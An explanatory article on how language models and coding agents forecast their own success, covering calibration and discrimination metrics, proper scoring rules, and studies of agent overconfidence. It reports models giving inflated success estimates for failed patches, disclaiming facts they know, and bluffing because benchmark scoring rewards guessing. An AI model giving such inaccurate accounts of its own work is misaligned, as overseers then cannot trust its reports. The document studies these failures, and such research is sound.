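# Training language models to predict their own success

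## What does it mean for a model to predict its own success?

A language model predicts its own success when it gives a probability that it will complete a task correctly. The model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An *agent* is a language model running in a loop with tools, so it can open files, run commands and react to the results. People who give an agent a task want it to succeed, and they want to be warned when it will fail. An agent that is good at solving tasks may still be bad at giving these warnings. Much of the vocabulary for judging them comes from meteorology, where forecasts of the chance of rain have long been checked against whether it rained.

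*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who has a bug in an authentication service and, before giving it to a coding agent, asks how likely the agent is to fix it. The forecast is 72%, because the issue is well defined, the error message shows where the fault is, and the codebase already contains a pattern to follow. While the agent works, a second copy of the model watches its progress and puts the chance at 78%. Once the patch is written, the estimate rises to 92%, and a reviewer told to look for flaws still gives 85%, but the patch fails.

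That failure alone does not convict the forecaster. A forecast of 72% leaves room for 28 failures in a hundred, and the engineer would need many more bugs before she could call the numbers wrong. (On 100 software tasks, Kaddour and colleagues did find the forecasts far too high.)

### Before, during and after the attempt

The information a model can use to predict its success depends on when it is asked. A model makes an *in-advance forecast* before it attempts the task, and an *after-the-fact assessment* once it has produced its answer or finished its work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) distinguish the two in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* and point out that researchers have given in-advance forecasts much less attention. A model can also make a forecast partway through the work.

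In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, a forecaster working before the agent starts can read the bug report and the code but cannot run or change anything. During the run, the forecaster sees the work so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, and at the end it sees the finished patch applied to the code. A forecast made in advance can be used to skip an attempt that will probably fail or to send the task to a stronger model. A falling forecast during the run can be a reason to stop early, and an assessment at the end can determine whether a human reviews the patch.

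Models that predict their success "in advance" don't all have the same information when they do so. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models on command-line tasks, gives the forecaster only the task description, which is less than Kaddour and colleagues allow. A reasoning model, which writes out hidden intermediate steps before it answers, can solve a short task in those steps and then "forecast" when it already has the solution. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero on their single-step coding tasks.

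*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two abbreviations that recur in this literature. *P(True)* is a model's probability that an answer it has already proposed is correct. To obtain it, the researchers show the model a question with its own answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of "(A)". *P(IK)*, short for "probability that I know", is a model's probability that it can answer a question, given before any answer has been proposed.

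P(IK) should match how often the model answers a question correctly. The researchers sample 30 answers to a question, and if 20 are right, the true value is two thirds. But this frequency doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge. The researcher Owain Evans gave them the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100, where picking numbers at random would give a right answer about three times in four. Kaddour and colleagues extend the idea to agents as P(IS), "probability that I succeed", where success depends on a chain of edits, commands and test runs.

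### Where the number comes from

The direct way to get a forecast is to ask the model for one, in numbers or words. Another way is to use the probabilities that a language model computes for each possible next token at every step. P(True) is one of these probabilities. Researchers also average the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, on the idea that a lower average means the answer is more likely to be wrong.

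A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to estimate some quantity, here the chance of success, from the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer). Training the probe doesn't change the model. P(IK) usually came from something similar, an extra output on top of the network, but Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with it, so the network itself could change to improve the prediction. Researchers can also draw many answers and measure *output consistency*, meaning how concentrated the answers are on one option, though a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

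These readings can disagree badly about the same items. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.086 between stated forecasts and the other signals (probes and agreement among samples). *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Probes on the same items rank a right answer above a wrong one in roughly 60% to 80% of random pairs.

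In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), token probabilities were the worst at separating agents' successful runs from failed ones, and a method based on internal activations did best in all nine pairings of model and environment. A network may therefore contain information about its success even when the model's stated forecast is poor, though a probe that reads this information accurately doesn't prove that the model can put it into words.

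### How training shapes a model

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. *Fine-tuning* continues on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, and shifts the same weights towards the behaviour they demonstrate. The examples can also pair a task with the model's success rate at it, which trains the model to forecast its own success.

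*Reinforcement learning* trains a model without example answers. The model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the result, and training raises the probability of the choices that earned reward. An *outcome reward* is 1 if the attempt solved the task and 0 if it did not. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from prompt to outcome.

The model picks its tokens partly at random, so rollouts of the same task differ. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, uses these differences to train the model. It runs a group of rollouts on each task and scores each rollout by its reward minus the group's average. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and two rollouts out of six succeed, the average is 1/3, so each success scores +2/3 and each failure −1/3. The update then makes the successful behaviour more likely and the failed behaviour less likely.

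The group of attempts also gives a rough estimate of how often the model solves the task, such as two times in six, without further attempts. The model's forecast should match this rate. Hathidara (2026) bases a training method on this estimate in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* An outcome reward alone does not use the estimate, so a model that fails gets zero whether it forecast a 95% or a 5% chance of success.

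### Calibration and discrimination

A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 0.3 was right or wrong, so every measure uses a collection of tasks. *Calibration* means that forecasts match frequencies, so about 70% of the tasks with a forecast of 70% succeed. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration to mean that, for every $p$ between 0 and 1, the probability of being correct among all cases with forecast $p$ is $p$.

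No finite sample can check that exactly, since hardly any two forecasts need share a value. The usual substitute is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The analyst sorts the forecasts into $M$ bins, often ten of equal width, compares the mean forecast in each bin with the share of its tasks that succeeded, and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert s_m-f_m\rvert$$

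Here $n_m$ is the number of tasks in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, $s_m$ is the share of tasks in the bin that succeeded, and $f_m$ is the bin's mean forecast. ECE depends on how the bins are chosen. Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of forecasts in each bin instead of using bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable. A cruder measure, *overconfidence*, is the mean forecast minus the actual success rate.

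*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher forecasts to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Its usual measure has a forbidding name, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one success and one failure at random and bet that the success had the higher forecast; the AUROC is the share of such bets that you win, with a tie counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. In symbols, with forecasts $c$, $N_1$ successes and $N_0$ failures:

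$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{N_1N_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{successes}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{failures}}h(c_i,c_j)$$

where $h$ is 1 if $c_i>c_j$, one half if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. Only the order matters. Halve every forecast and the AUROC stays where it was.

Even a forecaster that knows every task's exact success rate will usually have an AUROC below 1, because the outcome of each rollout depends partly on luck. Suppose the model solves half of the tasks in 80% of rollouts and the other half in 20%, and the forecasts are exactly 0.8 and 0.2. With one rollout per task, the expected AUROC is about 0.80, because the model fails some of the easy tasks and solves some of the hard ones. An AUROC of 0.8 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasts could be better.

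### Scoring rules that reward honesty

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast $c$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. Brier (1950) proposed the score at the United States Weather Bureau, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, because forecasters were tempted to focus on the scoring system rather than the weather and to announce something other than what they expected.

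A *proper scoring rule* removes the temptation: stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other statement does worse in expectation. The Brier score passes, and the proof takes one line. Let $p$ be the true probability that the task succeeds. The squared error is $(1-c)^2$ with probability $p$ and $c^2$ with probability $1-p$, so its expected value is

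$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The forecast $c$ affects only the term $(c-p)^2$, which is zero when $c=p$ and positive otherwise. The remaining term, $p(1-p)$, is the uncertainty of the outcome itself, which no choice of $c$ can reduce.

Training on absolute error would push a model towards forecasts of 0 and 1, even though this measure looks just as reasonable. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and forecasts $c$, its expected error is $p(1-c)+(1-p)c$. This is linear in $c$, so the best forecast is always 0 or 1 unless $p$ is exactly one half. For a task with $p=0.3$, an honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 0 has an expected error of 0.30.

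### Ten tasks, two forecasters

An agent attempts ten tasks and solves three. Forecaster A gives every task a 0.3 probability of success. Forecaster B gives 0.9 for each of the three tasks the agent solves and 0.7 for each of the other seven.

| Forecaster | 3 solved tasks | 7 failed tasks | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.346 | 1 |
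| B after rescaling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All of A's forecasts fall into one bin, where the mean forecast and the success rate are both 0.3, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. There are 21 ways to pair a solved task with a failed one, and A gives both tasks the same forecast in every pair.

B's forecasts fall into two bins. Its three forecasts of 0.9 are each 0.1 too low, and its seven forecasts of 0.7 are each 0.7 too high. The ECE is therefore 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.52, and the Brier score is (3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.346. In all 21 pairs of one success and one failure, B's forecast is higher for the success.

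A looks like a much better forecaster than B on ECE and Brier score. But only B helps someone choose which of the ten tasks to give the agent, because it ranks the right three above the rest.

B is also easy to repair. A *rescaling* replaces each forecast with another according to a fixed rule that keeps their order. Guo and colleagues describe several, among them Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with two parameters, and isotonic regression, which fits a staircase that never descends. Both learn the rule from tasks with known outcomes, and both assume that later tasks will resemble those. Isotonic regression would turn B's 0.7 into 0 and B's 0.9 into 1, and every forecast would then be perfect. (Ten tasks are far too few to trust such a rule outside an example.)

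No rule for adjusting the predictions can improve A's. Any rule turns ten identical numbers into ten identical numbers, and 0.3 is already the best single number to give for every task. A's entire Brier score is the $p(1-p)$ term at a success rate of 0.3. A lacks information about the individual tasks, and arithmetic on its output cannot supply it.

Real agents can end up close to A. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the after-the-fact assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the scaling preserves the order of the assessments. The forecasts now match the success rate on average, but they still give an engineer little help in choosing between two patches.

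Brier's own example has the same proportions, with rain on 3 of 10 occasions. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42 in his version, which is twice the modern figure because it adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". The actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19. Brier thought the constant forecast was the right choice for someone with no skill at telling one day from another, and he wanted the score to reward forecasts that improved on it.

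For a language model, the equivalent constant is the *base rate*, the share of tasks in a set that the model succeeds at. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can push its ECE towards zero by forecasting its overall accuracy for every task. A fall in ECE after training may therefore mean that the model has learned only its base rate.

In Hathidara's experiments on ALFWorld, a text-based environment of household tasks, training cut the ECE over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward. The mean forecast fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to this low base rate. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but a constant forecast of 0.057 would score about 0.054.

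### Forecasting as an ability of its own

A model's ability to forecast its own success might just be a by-product of being good at the tasks, in which case better models would forecast better without any effort to improve their forecasts. Evidence against this would be forecasts that improve while the success rate on the same tasks stays the same, or a success rate that rises without better forecasts.

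"Improve" has to refer to discrimination here, because calibration can change even when the forecasts don't. An agent that forecasts 0.8 for every task and solves 30% of them has an ECE of 0.5. If training raises its success rate to 80%, its ECE falls to zero, though it still forecasts 0.8 for every task. The Brier score also depends on the success rate. Kadavath and colleagues noticed that their smallest models got good Brier scores on programming problems because they almost always failed, which made the outcome easy to predict. Gneiting and Raftery similarly caution that a weather forecasting score for one place or season partly reflects how predictable the weather is in that place or season. A fair comparison holds the set of tasks fixed and, if possible, the success rate.

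Some evidence suggests that a model's ability to solve tasks and its ability to forecast its own success can change separately. In Hathidara's ALFWorld runs, the agent solved 20.1% of tasks before training and between 18.9% and 20.3% after it, while the AUROC of its forecasts over the first three steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. That is a moderate gain, from a small model and a single training run per reward. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally discriminated between their successes and failures no better than older and smaller ones, although Anthropic's Claude models did show an improving trend. A model with good forecasts may still have learned only which tasks are hard for any model, a doubt that Kadavath and colleagues raised about P(IK) when they introduced it.

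## How well do current models predict their own success?

Language models usually overestimate their chance of completing a particular coding task, but several recent models underestimate their factual knowledge or overall capability. Most recently, Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found in quick experiments that models current in December 2026 underestimate their overall capability. The more careful studies of forecasts on individual tasks date from December 2025 and February 2026. These studies tested models as released, without extra training in forecasting.

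### Short coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude) to estimate in advance their chance of solving each of the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Separately, each model attempted every task. In the forecasting prompt, the researchers warned the model that it might have to solve the problem later and that a failure would then be "a very costly mistake". They didn't mention overconfidence, and they allowed the model to reply only with a percentage.

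Every model's average forecast was higher than its actual success rate. Most models were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not.

Barkan and colleagues then ordered the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks. The Claude models became less overconfident with every step up in capability, in addition to the improvement in discrimination mentioned earlier. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend in overconfidence. However, most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models, and the Claude trend is based on a handful of models that differ in many ways besides capability.

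People might predict their own success no better than models do. Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasts for comparison, because hiring programmers for so many tasks would have been expensive. They cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues in which models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better, on trivia questions and hand-drawn illustrations. The AUROCs in that experiment were similar to those on BigCodeBench.

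### Forecasts during a long task

A model should be able to predict its success more accurately after working in a codebase than after only reading the bug report. Barkan and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix by editing a repository. They left out one issue because of a technical fault. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could make up to 70 tool calls per issue. After every call, the model forecast whether it would succeed, and after submitting its fix, it assessed whether it had succeeded. The prompt told the model that the accuracy of its forecasts was what counted, but that it should still try its best to fix the issue.

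For most models, the forecasts did not improve as the work went on, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average. GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, was the only one that became much less overconfident. Four models had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after their first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off.

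The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the run and later fell below its starting value. Their forecasts rose quickly on issues they would go on to fix and slowly but continually on issues they would fail to fix, so the gap between the two groups widened at first and narrowed later. Early forecasts would therefore have been more useful than late ones for stopping runs that were going to fail. Several Sonnet models regained some of the lost AUROC when the researchers asked them to reflect on the fix they had submitted.

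Barkan and colleagues tested four reasoning setups, which were no better than the others, and in some cases worse, in both overconfidence and discrimination. The researchers had thought that training a model to reason would also teach it to notice when it was on the wrong track.

### Harder tasks and larger gaps

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files and 107 lines of code on average. Three models attempted the tasks, and a second copy of each model forecast the first copy's chance of success. The table gives the mean forecast at each stage and the share of tasks each model solved, all in percent.

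| Model | In advance | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps | Finished patch | Finished patch, after a search for bugs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI) | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 | 27 |

When shown the finished patch, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average, but it had solved 35% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and had solved 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and had solved 27%. Gemini's forecasts before attempting the tasks averaged 99%, so they could differ very little between easy and hard tasks.

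The models' errors leaned toward overconfidence. Across all three models and every method of asking, 62% of the forecasts on failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of the forecasts on solved tasks gave a chance below 30%. A preference for their own work doesn't explain this. In a side test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches above Gemini's, and both were overconfident throughout.

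The best Brier scores that Kaddour and colleagues obtained with any prompt were 0.31 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, where lower is better. Although the models had read the code, forecasting each model's overall success rate for every task would have scored better, at about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 respectively. That baseline requires measuring the success rate first.

The models were weak at distinguishing the tasks they solved from those they failed, though a sample of 100 tasks is too small to measure exactly how weak. In advance, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75), 0.64 for Claude (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.53 for Gemini. After the fact, it was 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. The intervals are wide because there were few successes to compare with the failures, only 22 in Gemini's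 case.

All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the attempt than after it, even though they had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, but it is weak evidence, because three models would agree on a direction by chance one time in four. The larger study by Barkan and colleagues also found four models that were better at telling their successes from their failures after the work than at the start.

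One task illustrates how a finished patch could mislead a forecaster. The task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success. The main risk it named was that the fix depended on the exact name of a setting inside Chromium, which the agent had no way to look up. A forecaster that saw the finished patch found its logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

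### Doubt that carries no information

The models' forecasts of success fell during a run, but the falls were not concentrated on the runs that failed, so an engineer could not have used them as a warning of failure. Between the first and last checkpoints, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecast fell from 67% to 47% and Claude's from 58% to 17%. Claude's forecast fell on 97% of the tasks.

The average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. How far the forecast fell had no significant relationship with the outcome for GPT or Gemini. For Claude there was a weak relationship in the wrong direction, with the forecast falling by 46 points on runs that succeeded and by 38 on runs that failed. The only encouraging result is Gemini's AUROC, which rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the second and stayed there, but it is based on only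 22 successes.

Calibration improved for a while as the forecasts fell. GPT's ECE dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 over the run, but only because its forecasts moved closer to the low success rate. Its AUROC was 0.53 at both the start and the end. Once the patch was complete, the forecasts jumped back up, in Claude's case from 17% to 61%. They seem to have depended more on how finished and tidy the work looked than on its quality.

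Claude models became more confident during the runs of Barkan and colleagues and less confident during those of Kaddour and colleagues. Barkan and colleagues had the working model predict its own success, while Kaddour and colleagues gave the partial record to a separate copy and prompted it to consider signs of confusion. The tasks and model versions also differed, so it's hard to say why confidence moved in opposite directions. A person who deploys an agent can't assume that a rise or fall in its confidence is meaningful until they have checked it against outcomes in their own setup.

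### What a search for bugs adds

Kaddour and colleagues tried a prompt that told the forecaster to look for bugs before giving a probability, because a reviewer who wants a patch to work may look mainly for reasons to approve it. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

In one case the prompt worked as intended. A failed patch for the online catalogue OpenLibrary had added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer found the change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that had to look for bugs followed the data further, saw that another function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

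But when almost all forecasts are too high, anything that lowers them will improve the ECE. A bug search is more useful if it lowers the forecasts more on bad patches than on good ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by about as much on both, by 11 points on tasks it had solved and 12 on tasks it had failed, and its AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55. The Platt scaling described above improved the model's calibration far more, without a second review.

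The other two models lowered their forecasts more on failed tasks than on solved ones, which looks more like real information. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on solved ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Their AUROCs rose from 0.51 to 0.57 and from 0.55 to 0.64. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), and Claude's 0.64 only matches its AUROC before a patch was written. The bug search may help some models tell solved tasks from failed ones, but we would need several hundred tasks to be confident of that.

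### Facts that a model knows and disclaims

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, which tested whether models can identify what they have memorized. They studied this because financial analysts often test a model's market forecasts on past years, and the test is worthless if the model has memorized what happened. One safeguard is to ask the model whether it remembers the outcome.

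The FinDendro benchmark contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy: monthly figures such as inflation, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. In one prompt, the model has to pick the right value from a short list. For inflation in June 2023, the choices are 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. In another prompt, each value appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows the answer and once with a statement that it doesn't know and is guessing.

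A model could get many of these facts right by repeating the previous month's figure. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on 1,340 facts, excluding the numerical ones where this works, and weighted the interest-rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" scores only a third. Chance accuracy is about 27%.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it disclaims |
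|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 answered 76% of 1,340 facts correctly but claimed to know only roughly 45% of them, a figure calculated from the breakdown that Qian and colleagues give. Across all 2,226 facts, it claimed to know 38%. It also correctly answered 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. For example, it chose the option saying that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, but the guess attached to that option was the correct $55.51.

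GPT-5 was right far more often when it claimed to know the answer, and its claims stopped in the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter its knowledge ended. It underestimated what it knew mostly on questions about exact numbers. On share prices, it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5% of the time, while on Federal Reserve decisions it claimed to know about as often as it was right.

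It's debatable how much of this is an error. A model that assigns 75% probability to a share price could reasonably choose "I do not know" and still give that price as its best guess. FinDendro offers only two statements, so it can't distinguish a model that misjudges its memory from one that applies a strict standard for the word "know". Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using probabilities might give different results.

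The wording of the question also affects how often a model claims prior knowledge. When researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before the one in question, the share of answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 may have been following the instruction more than misjudging what it knew, but an analyst who relied on its claims would have mistaken recalled answers for predictions.

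Some models overestimate their knowledge. The two small Qwen models performed barely better than chance but labeled about 70% of the facts as known. Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021 but still labeled facts from as late as early 2023 as known.

Some researchers infer a model's confidence from what it does instead of asking the model to state it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which a model can answer a question or delegate it. If the model can use its own confidence, it should delegate more of the questions it found hard in an earlier round. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a LessWrong post about a game with similar choices, reports that models tend to behave overconfidently on reasoning questions, especially when they must write a short answer instead of choosing from a list. One explanation the post considers is that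 a list of options triggers a strong signal of not knowing. FinDendro uses lists and asks about facts, so its format may itself encourage modest answers. A coding agent has no list to choose from and has much to reason about.

### Newer models

AI companies release new models every few months, so the figures above may no longer describe the best ones. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities that it groups under awareness. Two of the tests concern self-prediction, and both use the same 453 difficult questions from the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and from Humanity's Last Exam. In one test, the model answers and then states its confidence, and its score is 1 minus the ECE. In the other, the model sees a question in a separate conversation and says yes or no to whether it could answer correctly.

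Most of the models did worse than people on the broader categories that include these tests. The weakest of three human groups (engineers, doctoral students and high-school students) beat the median model by 18.1% on metacognition and by 50.6% on self-awareness. Those categories also include different tasks, such as a questionnaire in which the model rates its own habits of thought. The yes-or-no test also has a weakness, because a model that fails 90% of the questions could score 90% by always answering "no".

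AwarenessBench doesn't supersede the earlier results, because Kaddour and colleagues tested more recent models. The newest models in AwarenessBench are from 2025 and include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Variengien tested models from late 2026. He calls his findings "quick experimental results", so they deserve less weight than a full study. He asked models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally identify them. Their answers gave the right family, such as Claude, but not the right size or version. He also asked them to estimate their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Recent models' estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest and Fable models are among its strongest.

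Variengien then gave the models access to the web and let them write and run code to test themselves. Their estimates hardly changed, and most of the change came from models that worked out when their knowledge ended and concluded that they must be newer than that date. He suspects that a model's picture of itself comes mainly from what its training text says about earlier AI systems, and that its success on millions of hard training problems has little effect on that picture.

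These experiments don't replace the task-by-task figures either, because a score on an index is not a forecast of whether a patch will work. But the gaps those figures show between predicted and actual success will probably be out of date soon, because overconfidence can shrink as success rates rise, even if the forecasts get no better.

### Too modest in general, too confident about this patch

The two errors come mostly from different models, so differences between generations may explain part of the contrast. They can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 claimed not to know facts that it did know, while the closely related GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2-Codex overestimated their success at coding.

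A model can in fact make both errors at once, because the chance of success depends on how hard the task is as well as on how able the model is. Suppose that both can be put on one scale, with ability $a$ and difficulty $d$, and that the probability of success is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A model with an ability of 1 has a probability of about 0.27 of succeeding at a task with a difficulty of 2. If the model estimates its ability at 0 and the difficulty at −1, its forecast is about 0.73. It is badly overconfident even though it underestimates its ability, because it underestimates the difficulty by more.

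This is only an illustration, and models may not combine two estimates in this way. But it fits the qutebrowser case, where the patch looked sound and the difficulty lay in a detail not visible in the patch. It also shows that correcting only one error can make forecasts worse. If the model in the example learned its true ability but kept its view of the task, its forecast would rise from 0.73 to 0.88.

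## Why does learning to solve tasks not teach a model when it will fail?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of tasks and a grader checks each attempt. A person who worked through that many problems with an answer key would learn which kinds she tends to get wrong. A model may not learn this, because training uses the results only to change how it solves the tasks. Researchers have suggested several other reasons why models predict their own success poorly, and the support for them ranges from proof to guesswork.

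### A reward that ignores the forecast

Suppose two agents solve the same 40 of 100 tasks. One forecasts a 0.9 chance of success on the tasks it will solve and 0.1 on the rest, while the other does the reverse. Their AUROCs are 1 and 0, but an outcome reward gives both agents 40 points, so training on that reward cannot favor the better forecaster.

It might seem that good forecasts would still spread by association. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful rollout more likely, including a line such as "I am 90% sure". But over many rollouts this effect cancels out. Suppose the model writes a solution $x$ and then a forecast $c$, and the reward $R(x)$ depends only on the solution. If $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities and $\nabla$ for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, the average update is

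$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid x)\big].$$

The left term improves the solutions. The right term acts on the forecasts, and it equals zero because the reward for a given solution is the same whatever the model forecasts afterwards. Each forecast the model writes therefore gets the same push upwards, and these pushes cancel because the probabilities of all possible forecasts must add up to 1.

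The same holds when the forecast comes before the attempt, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the attempt. A model that works more carefully after writing "this looks hard" would learn to write it before every task, even easy ones.

The proof covers only the direct effect. The update that improves the solutions also changes the weights that produce the forecasts. As a side effect, the forecasts can get better or worse, and only experiments can show which. Damani and colleagues found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that ordinary outcome rewards made calibration worse.

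In small models, at least, the side effects of ordinary training don't add up to useful forecasts. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten open-weight models to estimate their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. The estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with the models' actual accuracy. After the researchers had trained each model, together with a probe, to predict its accuracy, the correlation was 0.73 on topics outside the training set. (Part of the gain may come from reading the forecast off a probe instead of asking the model for a number.)

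### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring encourages models to bluff, as some exams encourage students to. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. But on a test with 0/1 scoring, even a random date would do better on average than "I don't know", since it would be right about once in 365 tries.

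Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never has the best expected score, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, because an abstention always scores 0 and an answer with any chance of being right scores more than 0 on average.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use this kind of scoring and give no credit for admitting ignorance. On SWE-bench, for example, a patch either passes the tests or fails. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades responses on a ten-point scale. Even there, admitting ignorance may score lower than a passable response that contains made-up facts.

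Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. The test's instructions name a threshold $t$, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, while a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score of an answer is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p(1-t)-(1-p)t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

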